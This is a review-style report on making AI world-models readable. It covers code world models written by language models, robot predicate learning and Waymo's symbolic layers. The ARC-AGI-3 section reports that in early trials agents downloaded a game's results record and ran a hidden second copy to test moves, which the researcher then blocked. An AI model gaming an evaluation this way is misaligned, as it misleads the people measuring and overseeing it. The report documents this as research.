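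The fourth step works for the fridge but may fail for larger datasets. A network with 10,000 parameters of 16 bits each would take 160,000 bits, ten times as many as the fridge's table, so nobody would choose it for this job. But Ruthenis has much larger datasets in mind, such as the Pile, a text collection of about 7 trillion bits. A network with 8 billion such parameters would add 128 billion bits, less than 2 per cent of that, and could shorten the encoding of the text by far more. Measuring length in Python therefore excludes opaque networks only if some readable program does the same job in fewer bits. Ruthenis expects such a program to exist because of the layers in the second step, but this is a conjecture.

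The best description might also need concepts that are awkward to express in Python. The process would then define a more suitable language in Python and write the rest of the model in it. Ruthenis expects the simplest definitions to form a chain of small steps, each built from terms already defined. A reader could pick any entry, trace its terms back to ordinary Python, and then work forwards again.

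### Three subproblems

Ruthenis divides the task into three subproblems, which had reached very different stages in September 2025:

- Abstraction-learning means finding the high-level thing that a set of low-level measurements has in common, such as the cell that a collection of molecules forms. The method would separate information that only one part carries from information that several parts repeat and information that appears only when parts are combined. Ruthenis considered the theory well developed and the problem highly tractable.
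- "Truesight" means recognising a known thing when it turns up in different data. A porter who walks past a camera occupies different pixels in each frame, so no fixed rule can link certain pixels to the porter. Ruthenis had a conceptual understanding of this problem but no formal version.
- Dataset-assembly means sorting raw data into comparable samples. Learning an abstraction requires many examples of it, but finding those examples requires some idea of what to look for. Ruthenis had only preliminary ideas for breaking this circle.

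Ruthenis gave three to five years as an optimistic estimate for the whole project and under a decade as a realistic one. Mathematical AI systems might do years of this work quickly once the problems were stated formally. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, but the second and third subproblems were not yet in a form that such a system could work on.

### Objections and replies

Ruthenis points to people as proof that a powerful world-model can be readable to the mind that uses it. Critics of the agenda reply that people can't read most of what they know. For example, someone who writes well with the right hand can't look up how it's done and write with the left, and people produce grammatical sentences long before anyone teaches them the rules. Ruthenis accepts this but argues that conscious knowledge still includes all of science and technology, and that a superhuman model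 as clear as that knowledge would be extremely valuable.

That reply applies better to the results of science than to the process. Scientists have to explain a finding to each other before it becomes common knowledge, so published science consists of explainable steps. But a good scientist's sense of which idea to try next is often as hard to explain as how to ride a bicycle. One critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that making a world-model readable would set it back about four generations, so that one taken from a future GPT-10 would be about as useful as an ordinary GPT-6.

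Another objection is that powerful predictors must be complex, as Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved in 2006. The main idea of the proof is that for any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, there is a slightly longer program that runs the first and always outputs the opposite bit. The first program gets every bit of this sequence wrong. So a predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to n bits must itself be at least roughly n bits long.

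Ruthenis answers that a long description doesn't have to be a tangled one. Wikipedia is far too long for anyone to hold in mind, but people use it easily because they can go straight to the article they need. This is a good answer for someone who wants to learn one thing from the model, but a weaker one for someone who has to check the whole model for anything dangerous.

Short programs can also be hard to read. In contests to write the shortest code for a task, the winning entries are notoriously obscure. Scoring programs by length would even favor naming a variable `p` over `person_in_path`. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes that practical adjustments will fix it. One critic doubted that any language could make all compressible things understandable. Ruthenis replied that the hope rests partly on the universe being understandable, so the reply depends on the second step of the argument.

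Critics also argued that companies get more from enlarging opaque networks than from paying people to make readable ones, because computing power grows exponentially while the number of skilled researchers barely changes. Ruthenis intends to automate everything except the final reading, and expects readers to go directly to the modules they need. One critic objected that this much automation would require AI that can already do AI research by itself. The experiments below weaken that objection for small worlds, where language models write and correct the programs with almost no human labour.

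Critics also objected that a system could learn endless facts, for instance about the wrinkles in a shirt, and that without goals it would have no basis for preferring useful ones. Ruthenis proposes that people direct it by choosing the data. A model of the whole world would also have to predict people and AI systems, and critics feared that a simulated agent might try to manipulate whoever was running the simulation. Ruthenis regards this as one of the main dangers and suggests starting with subjects such as biology, where the data needn't describe agents.

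### Programs written by language models

A researcher in program induction, the field that derives programs from examples, thought the agenda would require a revolution in that field. The researcher mentioned that Kevin Ellis, a computer scientist at Cornell University, had long combined program induction with neural networks. Ellis's group has also built some of the best-known systems in which a language model writes a world model.

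In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), a language model writes Python functions that predict how each action changes the world and when it brings a reward. When a prediction is wrong, the language model revises the code. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner using it can find some way to reach a reward. This gives the agent something to try before it has ever succeeded. In simple grid worlds and planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning.

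*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the finished program makes predictions without the language model. A person who reads the program therefore sees everything that produces its predictions.

### DeepMind's board and card games

The strongest results on playing games this way come from *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading language model, the rules of a game in English and records of five matches. The model wrote Python functions that list the legal moves, calculate the result of each move and detect when the game is over. Software turned the five records into tests, and the model corrected its code until the code passed them all or the model reached the limit of 500 attempts.

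The agent chooses each move using Monte Carlo tree search, a standard planning method that simulates many continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. It ran 1,000 simulations before each move. In card games, the agent also has to guess what it can't see, so the language model wrote another function that proposes a possible history of deals and moves. A test replays that history in the program and checks that it would have shown the player the cards the player actually saw.

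Lehrach and colleagues tested ten games, including four that they invented so that Gemini couldn't have learned them in training. In all five games without hidden information, such as backgammon and Connect Four, the code was correct. The agent played about as well as one with the game's real code, and it beat Gemini when Gemini chose moves directly. The agent beat or matched Gemini in four of the five games with hidden information and lost in one, an invented game called Hand of War.

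Code writing failed most clearly on gin rummy. After 500 attempts, the program predicted only 75 per cent of new moves correctly, compared with at least 98 per cent in the other four games with hidden information. Its guesses about hidden history passed only 54 per cent of new tests, and only 10 per cent when the training records left out the hidden cards. Lehrach and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the scoring, which has several stages with their own rules. The agent still did better than Gemini at gin rummy, mainly because Gemini often forfeited by failing to give a legal move in time.

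Both players had the same rules and records, but only one searched through 1,000 simulated games, so search probably accounts for much of the advantage. The design is easy to inspect because the agent plays without a neural network. The rules and the code that guesses the hidden cards are written in Python, and the search follows a published method. A reader could still find it hard to say why the agent chose a particular move, because the choice depends on statistics from the 1,000 simulated games.

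### A program that passed every test and still lost

A program can agree with every recorded game and still omit an important rule. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied this using a small board game with an extra tiebreak based on the pieces each side has left at the move limit. The tiebreak decided 2.5 per cent of games between random players but about half of those between competent players.

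A world-model without the tiebreak could match every move in a sample of random games, and it correctly modelled more than 98 per cent of the positions that came up in competent play. But a planner using it scored only 40.4 per cent against a planner with the true rules across 4,800 games, counting draws as half. A planner with the true rules scored 49.5 per cent in the same arrangement, so the missing rule lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points.

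Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm:

harm = cost × (1 − r)^N

Here r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule, and N is the number of games in the test. With ten test games, the chance of missing the tiebreak is 0.975¹⁰, or 78 per cent, and the expected harm is 7.1 points. With 100 games, the chance falls to 8 per cent and the harm to 0.7 points. But if a rule comes up in only one random game in 1,000, a test of 100 games still misses it 90 per cent of the time. A hospital robot's program could similarly match months of records and still lack the rule that the fire doors close when the alarm sounds.

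The choice of test games can matter more than their number. In a second game, called Beacon, a faulty program passed all 8,156 checks on random games and then lost every real game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game played by a competent planner exposed the fault. Someone who knows the rules might also notice from reading the code that the tiebreak is missing, even if no test game uses it.

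More examples didn't repair the first program. Two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5 models correctly translated written rules into code but didn't work out the missing rule from examples, even when the examples showed it in use. This is a problem for Ruthenis's agenda, which needs a process that discovers rules nobody has written down.

### Atari games in 4,000 lines

Without written rules, an agent has to find them by watching. WorldCoder tries to fit everything into one program, which becomes very hard when a game has many kinds of object. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, split the task into hundreds of small programs, each of which describes one regularity. One program might state that touching a skull kills the player, and another that pressing "left" on a platform moves the player 2 pixels left. Each gives probabilities for the things it covers, and the system combines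 them by multiplication:

p(next state) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × …

The weights θ come from training, which raises the weights of programs that predict well. The system deletes programs whose weights fall too low.

Suppose the player presses "left" near a ladder. One program, with weight 2, assigns a probability of 0.8 to moving left and 0.2 to staying still. Another, with weight 1, assigns 0.3 and 0.7. Moving left gets a score of 0.8² × 0.3 = 0.192, and staying still gets 0.2² × 0.7 = 0.028. The system rescales these scores to add up to 1, which gives moving left a probability of 87 per cent.

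Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested this on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key. The system began with a demonstration of less than a minute, then learned from up to 3,000 steps of its own play. In the demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge, the player never reached the key. The researchers also rearranged familiar objects to make a new version of each game, for which they gave no demonstration.

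| Agent | Pong | New Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | New Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep reinforcement learning, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

A score of 100 in Montezuma's Revenge means that the agent got the first key, which no other method managed. Getting the key is a small part of the full game, and the planner succeeded in only 5 of 9 attempts, or 4 of 9 in the new version. In Pong, PoE-World learned quickly but still lost by 12 points, while deep reinforcement learning won easily after far more practice.

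The world-model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, compared with fewer than 100 for WorldCoder's. The shorter program let the player fly around the screen and included bullets that don't exist in the game. Ruthenis's principle of description length can still favour the longer program, because a program that leaves out the ladders needs many corrections, which add to the description length. But in a test on random frames, even the longer program predicted the complete next state correctly only 31 per cent of the time.

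The longer program is also harder to read than its length suggests. Each small program is simple, but several can affect the same prediction, so a reader has to find all of them and consider their weights. Like the SCoBots, the system received its objects from OCAtari, which the researchers had to adjust by hand for both games. Because the system doesn't learn directly from pixels, the experiment doesn't show that a machine can find its own symbols in raw data, which Ruthenis's agenda requires.

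### Programs or notes in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of abstract puzzle games without instructions. Players must work out what each action does and what the goal is, using as few actions as possible. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as people do on their first attempt. In March 2026, leading AI systems scored below 1 per cent. Two months later, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) described an agent that solved 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58 per cent.

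The agent, a language model that can run code, writes the suspected rules of the game in Python, checks that the program reproduces every screen it has seen, and tries out plans in the program before using up real actions. The system also regularly prompts it to replace special cases with general rules, as a practical substitute for minimising description length. Another program carries out the plan step by step and stops as soon as the real screen differs from the prediction, much as PLANEX checked Shakey's progress.

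These agents inferred rules from play alone, which Aguilar Martín's models failed to do. This may be because the agents could choose their own experiments and often spent hours on a single game. But they sometimes settled on a wrong program and kept refining it instead of considering another.

The agent could also send moves directly to the game instead of acting through its program. In early trials, one agent appears to have downloaded a record of results for its game, and another started a second copy of the game to try out moves without having them count. Rodionov blocked both methods before the runs reported in the paper.

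In a second study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), Rodionov tested whether the agent needed a program. One version kept only written notes about the game, though it could run short pieces of code. A second version also maintained a program, a third was told to simplify it, and a fourth also checked it against every recorded screen. The table shows their scores in per cent on the 25 public games. The effort settings, from lowest to highest, are high, xhigh and max.

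| Model and effort | Notes only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

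A better language model helped more than a better way of writing down the rules. An unchecked program sometimes did worse than notes. The checked program came first overall every time, although in one game it scored 4.8 per cent with GPT-5.5 at xhigh effort, while notes scored 90.6 per cent. It also used 1.8 to 3.4 times as much as notes by a measure based on tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Rodionov ran each version only once per game, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

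With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both versions of the agent completed all 183 levels. The version with notes used 10,111 actions and the version with a checked program used 7,758, compared with 17,135 for people. These games are easier than the benchmark's private ones, and they were released before GPT-5.6 Sol, so its training data may have included them.

This gives a company that wants only a high score little reason to pay for a program. But a program is clearly more useful than notes to someone who wants to inspect the agent, because they can run it to check whether it predicts what happens next, while notes can only be read. In both versions, an opaque language model still chooses the actions, and nothing forces it to follow the program or notes it has written.

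### Whether people can read the programs

Researchers often cite readability as an advantage of these programs. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) predicts that the approach will lead to "interpretable" agents, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes code as something people can inspect, replay and verify separately from the language model. But the experiments with WorldCoder, PoE-World, DeepMind's games and ARC-AGI-3 measured scores, accuracy and cost, not whether a person could read a program and predict what it would do. Rodionov's second study states that it involved no human participants.

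A programmer could probably understand WorldCoder's program of under 100 lines in a few minutes, but that program wrongly let the player fly. A useful test would be to remove one rule from a larger, more accurate program, as Aguilar Martín did with the tiebreak, and see how often readers notice. Other researchers could start with the programs that the ARC-AGI-3 agents wrote, which Rodionov has published.

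## How do robots and driverless cars use symbolic layers?

Robots use symbolic layers mainly for planning. A neural network predicts which named statements about a scene are true, and a conventional planner uses those statements to choose a sequence of actions. Waymo's driverless cars keep a list of objects and road features alongside the unreadable vectors their networks compute with, and the list helps software check where the car is about to go. Robots and driverless cars have to find objects with cameras and other sensors, so perception errors matter much more for them than for the game-playing agents, which mostly received their objects from software.

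Much of robotics has moved away from symbolic layers. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift to vision-language-action models, which turn images and an instruction directly into movements. It also reports renewed interest in having language models write programs for robots.

### Inventing predicates by trial and error

A predicate is a true-or-false statement about one or more objects, such as `person(p1)` or `in_path(p1)`. Shakey's programmers wrote its predicates by hand. *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets a simulated robot invent its own predicates.

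Each predicate is a short Python function that can query a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images. To evaluate `Holding(block2)`, the function first checks the gripper and returns false if the fingers are open. Otherwise, it crops the camera image to the gripper and the block and queries the model about whether the robot is holding block 2. Numbers drawn on the image identify the blocks. The model also receives the previous image and action, because the robot's arm may hide the block. Some predicates need no image. For example, `OnPlate` is true if a block rests directly on the plate or on another block that is on the plate.

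The robot starts with basic skills, such as picking up and placing objects, but with almost no knowledge of when they work. It learns in a loop:

1. The robot makes plans with its current predicates and tries them out. Many fail at first, because it assumes that its skills work almost anywhere.
2. The vision-language model compares situations in which a skill succeeded and failed, and writes predicates that might explain the difference. It also writes predicates for what a skill changed, and builds new ones from those it already has.
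3. A search program selects a small set of predicates that predicts success and failure well, with a penalty for complexity.
4. The system works out each skill's conditions and effects, in the form that STRIPS used.

In a coffee-making task, the machine turns on only when the jug is inside it, so the robot needs a predicate for whether the jug is in the machine.

Liang and colleagues tested the system in five simulated settings. The robot practised on 5 to 20 tasks in each, then faced tasks with more objects and harder goals. In one setting, the robot had to discover that a machine started only if the blocks on its two sides balanced. In another, it had to recognise that the task was impossible because some blocks were too heavy to lift. The robot solved nearly all the test tasks, about as many as a planner with predicates designed by people. A vision-language model that planned directly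 did much worse, and sometimes tried to take blocks from the middle of a stack.

These results provide little evidence about perception in ordinary rooms, since the simulator gave the robot the objects' positions. *ExoPredicator* (2025) extends the method to worlds that change over time, but also simplifies perception.

### Planning with predicates on a real robot

Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, tested a closely related method, pix2pred, on Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The system learned from 6 recordings of people clearing and wiping a table and 10 of people operating a juicer. A vision-language model proposed predicates, often more than 100, and a search kept a few useful ones, such as `IsEraser` and `OnFloor`. In simulation, a version that kept every proposed predicate failed completely because it fitted its few examples too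 closely.

The real robot's system produced a correct plan in all 15 cleaning tests and 10 of 15 juicing tests. A vision-language model that planned directly from the same demonstrations produced correct plans in 11 and 5. The predicates helped most when the robot had to combine familiar steps for a new goal. In a simulated burger kitchen, about half the tests began with the robot already holding something, which never happened in its demonstrations. The direct planner didn't put the object down before reaching for another. Pix2pred had invented a `HandEmpty` predicate, so its planner had the robot free its hand first.

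Every failure in the real-world tests happened because the vision-language model got a predicate wrong. The learned rules were correct, so a person who corrected the wrong fact could in principle have fixed the plan, though the researchers didn't test this.

The model could also output "unknown", which the system treated as false. That is a reasonable default for `IsEraser`, but it would be dangerous for `in_path(p1)`, because the hospital robot would drive on whenever it couldn't determine whether a person was in the way. A person also had to describe every relevant object in advance, for example as "small round coffee table", and the method assumed that all objects stayed in view. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) describes a system that combines predicates proposed by such models with predicates learned from data, which could reduce the dependence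 on a general model.

### Learning predicates from safety rules

NEUPRO starts with the rules and learns what their predicates look like. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, designed it to judge whether a scene is safe. People write the rules in logic, because the researchers think that the responsible institution should decide what counts as safe. One rule might read:

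unsafe if `holding(robot, x)` and `sharp(x)` and `close_to(x, person)`

An existing object detector finds the objects in an image, and a small network gives each predicate a value between 0 and 1. NEUPRO multiplies the values of statements joined by "and", and negates a statement by replacing its value v with 1 − v. For example, if a robot is probably holding scissors near a nurse, with values of 0.9 for `holding`, 1 for `sharp` and 0.8 for `close_to`, the combined statement has a value of 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.72.

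The same rule may apply to several objects. NEUPRO combines their results with a smooth version of the maximum:

γ ln(e^(x₁/γ) + e^(x₂/γ) + …)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the results for the separate objects, and γ sets how closely the formula follows the true maximum. If a scalpel on the table scores 0.09 and γ is 0.1, the combined result stays at about 0.72.

Training needs only a label for whether each rule holds in an image, not a label for every predicate. If someone labels the scissors scene safe, training lowers the 0.72 by reducing both `holding` and `close_to`. One image isn't enough to tell which value was wrong, but many images with different combinations of predicates can help. The system may still learn a reasoning shortcut, in which predicates with the wrong meanings fit all the labels.

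Ye and colleagues tested NEUPRO on photographs of real robots in seven types of task, including pointing objects at people and holding them above a laptop. It classified 92 to 100 per cent of scenes correctly, depending on the task. Ordinary networks trained separately for each task scored 79 to 98 per cent and matched NEUPRO on one task. Across all seven tasks, NEUPRO scored 92 per cent, while Qwen3.5, a vision-language model with 9 billion parameters, scored 55 per cent even with the rules in its prompt. The comparison with Qwen3.5 favours NEUPRO, which had trained on such images, and much larger vision-language models exist.

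A more revealing test changed the object but kept the positions the same. For example, holding a cup above a laptop is unsafe, but holding a towel there is safe. NEUPRO judged every such scene correctly, using background knowledge about which objects are hard. Without the rules, Qwen3.5 was right on 96 per cent of the scenes with soft objects and none of those with hard objects, so it called almost everything safe.

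NEUPRO has only evaluated still images, and no robot has acted on its output. The researchers checked each predicate on just five test images, too few to establish that it means what its name suggests. The system also has no information about objects the detector misses. If the detector missed a crouching patient, no rule about people could apply to that patient, and the explanation would still look sensible.

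### Reviewing a plan before the robot moves

Predicates describe the scene, but people can also inspect what the robot intends to do about it. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, built a robot arm that shows its plan to a user before moving. They compared two ways of producing the plan:

- In the tool-use version, a language model breaks a spoken request into steps and carries them out through a fixed set of tested commands, such as moving to a position or closing the gripper.
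- In the formal version, the language model describes the current situation and the goal in PDDL, a standard planning language that grew out of STRIPS. Engineers have already written down what the robot can do, and a conventional planner called Fast Downward finds the steps.

In a total of 65 trials across 13 tasks, the tool-use version succeeded every time and the formal version 91 per cent of the time. The formal version was slightly faster, at 6.83 seconds per step instead of 7.20, but the language model sometimes made syntax errors in the PDDL. Even if each version had all 65 trials, the gap would be only about six failures.

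In return, the formal version guarantees that if the language model sets a goal the robot can't reach from the stated situation, the planner finds no plan and the robot stays still. But the guarantee covers only the problem as written. If a porter asks for clean linen and the model sets the goal of moving the dirty linen, the planner will produce a valid plan for the wrong job.

A person might catch that mistake by reading the plan. In a demonstration, a user told the robot to swap two actions, and it revised the plan before starting. Sangchai and colleagues conclude that human review "effectively mitigates action hallucinations", meaning steps that are impossible or make no sense. They didn't compare results with and without review, so their experiments don't support this conclusion. In a separate test, the vision system named 85 per cent of 25 objects correctly. A reviewer who reads "pick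 up the red cube" can't tell from those words if the robot has applied the label to a different object.

Later work suggests that syntax errors can be fixed. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) reports that language models produced accurate plans for scheduling problems 0.1 per cent of the time when they wrote PDDL directly, but 79.3 per cent when they first described the problem's structure in ordinary language. Other systems check the PDDL and let the model correct it. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports a success rate of 89.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 per cent for the best earlier method it tested. *PDDL-ART* (2026) reports that 95 per cent of its plans for robot tasks were feasible.

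Language models can also control a robot by writing ordinary code. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) reports that agents based on GPT-6 Astra had a 14 per cent higher success rate when they wrote Python programs than when they called the robot's skills one at a time, and used 65 per cent fewer tokens. Such a program can branch depending on what the robot finds, so a reviewer has to consider several possible sequences of actions instead of one.

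Software can help review an AI system's plans. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a logic program to check a language model's plans for household tasks. Another language model searched safety documents, drafted the safety rules and cited the sentences that supported them. Experts then accepted, rejected or corrected each draft, and approved 92 rules in two days.

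When the checker finds a hazard, it returns the reasons, such as that the microwave is on and the pot inside is metal, so that the planner can find a safer way to do the task. When it lacks a fact, it asks the user, whereas classical planners treat any unlisted fact as false, much as pix2pred treated "unknown" as false. In tests with this checker, none of the system's actions were hazardous, and it met 77.3 per cent of the goal conditions, more than any other method tested. It needed 1.1 rounds of correction on average. The safety result still depends on perception and on the coverage of the rules. If the vision system records a hot pan as cold, for example, the checker can't detect that hazard.

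### From detected objects to steering commands

Driverless cars need to decide continuously, so nobody can approve each plan. Their symbolic layer has to help software act safely and let engineers investigate afterwards. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From bits to atoms*, list the usual parts of a driving system as localization, perception, prediction, planning and motion control. As a car approaches a cyclist, they work roughly as follows:

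1. Localization finds the car's position on a map.
2. Perception adds the cyclist to a list of objects, with a type, position and speed.
3. Prediction estimates where the cyclist might go, for example a 70 per cent chance of continuing straight and a 30 per cent chance of moving out.
4. Planning chooses a path and speed that keep the car clear of the likely paths.
5. Motion control turns the chosen path into steering and braking.

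As with the hospital robot, an engineer can trace a near miss to the stage that failed. But each stage passes on only what its format allows. If the cyclist glances over one shoulder before moving out, and the object list has no entry for the glance, the prediction stage can't use it.

An end-to-end network avoids this loss by learning to turn sensor data directly into driving. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing such systems. Tesla previously used handwritten code but found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. For example, a driver behind a slow cyclist has to weigh the cyclist's safety against the delay to everyone behind, and it is hard to write a rule that gets the balance right on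 every road. Tesla therefore replaced the code with an end-to-end network.

Waymo has moved in the same direction, though less far. It began in 2009 as Google's driverless-car project and gradually replaced its many specialised models, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green, with fewer, larger ones. Waymo researchers have also built EMMA, an experimental model that turns camera data directly into both a planned path and a list of objects and road features. As Understanding AI points out, this makes the usual contrast between the two companies too simple. But EMMA may produce the list without using it to choose the path.

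### Waymo's objects and vectors

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that uses both symbols and embeddings. One part combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and their properties. It also produces embeddings, which are vectors of numbers that can carry details the list leaves out. A second part, trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, this part can signal that the car should take another route. A third part uses these outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose paths for the car.

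The embeddings carry information that the list leaves out, so an engineer who changed a pedestrian's entry in the list couldn't be sure that the proposed path would change. Training also corrects the whole model together, so its parts can learn to exchange any information that improves the driving, even if it has no name.

The explicit objects also let Waymo check the model's output while the car is driving, and a separate validation layer verifies each proposed path. If the model proposed driving through a spot where the list showed a road worker, such a check could reject the path without anyone having to understand the embeddings. For simulation, Waymo builds scenes from compact descriptions of this kind, generates the matching sensor data, and uses the explicit objects to judge how well the car drove.

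This arrangement limits what the system can do but gives up some control over how it decides. It could work well for collisions, which are easy to define by position and speed. It is less useful for hazards that aren't on the list. If the check and the planner rely on the same perception system, a worker whom that system misses will be missing from the data both use. Designers can partly allow for such errors by setting wider safety margins.

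### Waymo's safety record and the closed freeways

Tsui (2026) reports in *ML at Waymo* that Waymo's cars had 82 to 92 per cent fewer crashes than average human drivers in the same cities, based on more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to December 2025. The range covers crashes that caused any injury, those that caused serious injury or death, and those that set off an airbag.

Waymo's cars have done much worse at freeway closures. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company to stop driving on the state's freeways (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026). Three of its cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were setting up a blockade on Interstate 280. Nobody was hurt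 and no cars collided. Waymo had already paused freeway driving in several cities in May to improve how its cars handled construction zones, and the department noted that the problem had returned despite earlier corrections.

Waymo then suspended freeway driving nationwide. It had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Recalls followed later in the month (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

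The evidence doesn't show that the explicit objects caused either the low crash rate or the closures. The crash figures compare Waymo with human drivers, not with the same car without an object list. Waymo's cars also have several kinds of sensor, detailed maps, extensive simulation and years of driving data, any of which could account for much of the advantage. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) puts the combination of sensors first. Comparing Waymo with Tesla wouldn't isolate the effect of the explicit objects either, because Tesla relies on cameras alone.

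The freeway incidents are just as hard to interpret, because the public accounts don't identify the part that failed. The cars may not have detected the cones, or may have detected them without recognising that the lane was closed. The planner may have had the right information and still produced a bad plan, or the validation layer may have had no rule against entering a closed lane. An explicit record of objects should help Waymo's engineers tell some of these cases apart, and publishing what the cars recorded would help show how useful such records are. The problem returned after May, which shows that even a company with this kind of record can struggle to correct a known fault.

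A better test would remove the object list and the path check from one of Waymo's systems, keep the sensors and training data the same, and run both versions through the same simulated drives. Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they couldn't meet its safety standard. That experience is relevant, but he gave no figures in the interview, and Waymo would benefit commercially if regulators held its rivals to the same standard.

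## Do the symbols mean what their names say?

Symbols do not necessarily mean what their names suggest. A program runs the same way if someone replaces every name in it with a random string, so a name alone is no evidence of what a symbol stands for. Systems that learn their concepts can perform well despite two kinds of mismatch: reasoning shortcuts, in which wrongly matched symbols still give right answers, and leakage, in which a concept's value carries more information than its name describes.

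### What a label proves

John Wentworth made the argument about random strings in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. It starts from a small causal diagram of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. The season affects both the rain and whether a sprinkler is used, either of which can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The calculations don't use any of the words that make the diagram look easy to understand. With different labels, the same diagram could show how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

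If an engineer renames `person` to `x17` wherever it occurs in the hospital robot, the robot still stops for the same things. A technician who wants to know what `x17` stands for has to show the robot many scenes, record when `x17` is true and look for what the scenes where it is true have in common. Researchers study unlabelled neurons in the same way. Wentworth concludes that models built from logic or probability are no easier to interpret than neural networks. On this view, the success of neural networks may even be lucky, because nobody thinks they understand a number that has no label.

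Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, described an older form of this difficulty in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as the question of how to connect raw perceptual data with abstract concepts. Someone learning a language from a dictionary written entirely in that language has a similar problem, because each definition leads only to more unfamiliar words. Adding rules to a store such as Cyc likewise connects symbols to other symbols. A robot's perception part has to connect them to the world.

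Readers of Wentworth's essay objected that the number of unlabelled parts matters. If a symbolic model needs 5 of them to do a job and a neural network needs 5,000, a person could investigate all 5. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can interpret either model.

Others pointed to structure, since a diagram like Pearl's comes with a known procedure for drawing conclusions from it. If researchers discovered that a neural network was running this procedure on an enormous diagram, they would count it as great progress, even if they couldn't interpret the diagram's parts. Engineers who build a system to run the procedure know from the start that it does. Wentworth partly accepted the point, but replied that the diagram itself is a circuit, much as a neural network is. Structure also narrows down what a symbol can mean. If the robot stops whenever `x17` is in its path, `x17`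 is unlikely to stand for the colour of the floor, though it could still stand for people, carts or both.

People can also test whether a symbol matches its name. A technician can collect a thousand corridor images, mark which ones show a person, and compare the marks with the values of `person`. Wentworth could answer that the same test works on a neuron. But with a symbol, the technician knows from the name what to test, and in a strict concept bottleneck the action part has no source of information about people other than `person`. Annotators often use the name too, when they decide which training images to mark.

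A researcher who works on probabilistic programs, which describe how data might have arisen, was more optimistic about large symbolic models. Their examples were the Unity game engine, Pixar's rendering software and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. Each is too complex for one person to understand fully but far easier to interpret than a neural network, which shows that size alone doesn't make a model unreadable. However, people wrote these programs piece by piece with meanings in mind, so they are weak evidence about a machine-learned model of similar size.

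Steven Byrnes doubted that a learned model of the whole world would stay readable. Such a model would need to cover everything from the usual colour of tyres to when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. It might be a billion times more complicated than the small learned programs that draw handwritten characters. Byrnes also asked how anyone would automatically attach English labels to the physicist Ed Witten's mathematical intuitions. He agreed that symbolic models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but expected both to be very hard to interpret by the time they matched human abilities. No experiment has settled this, because the readable models learned so far are tiny by comparison.

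### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

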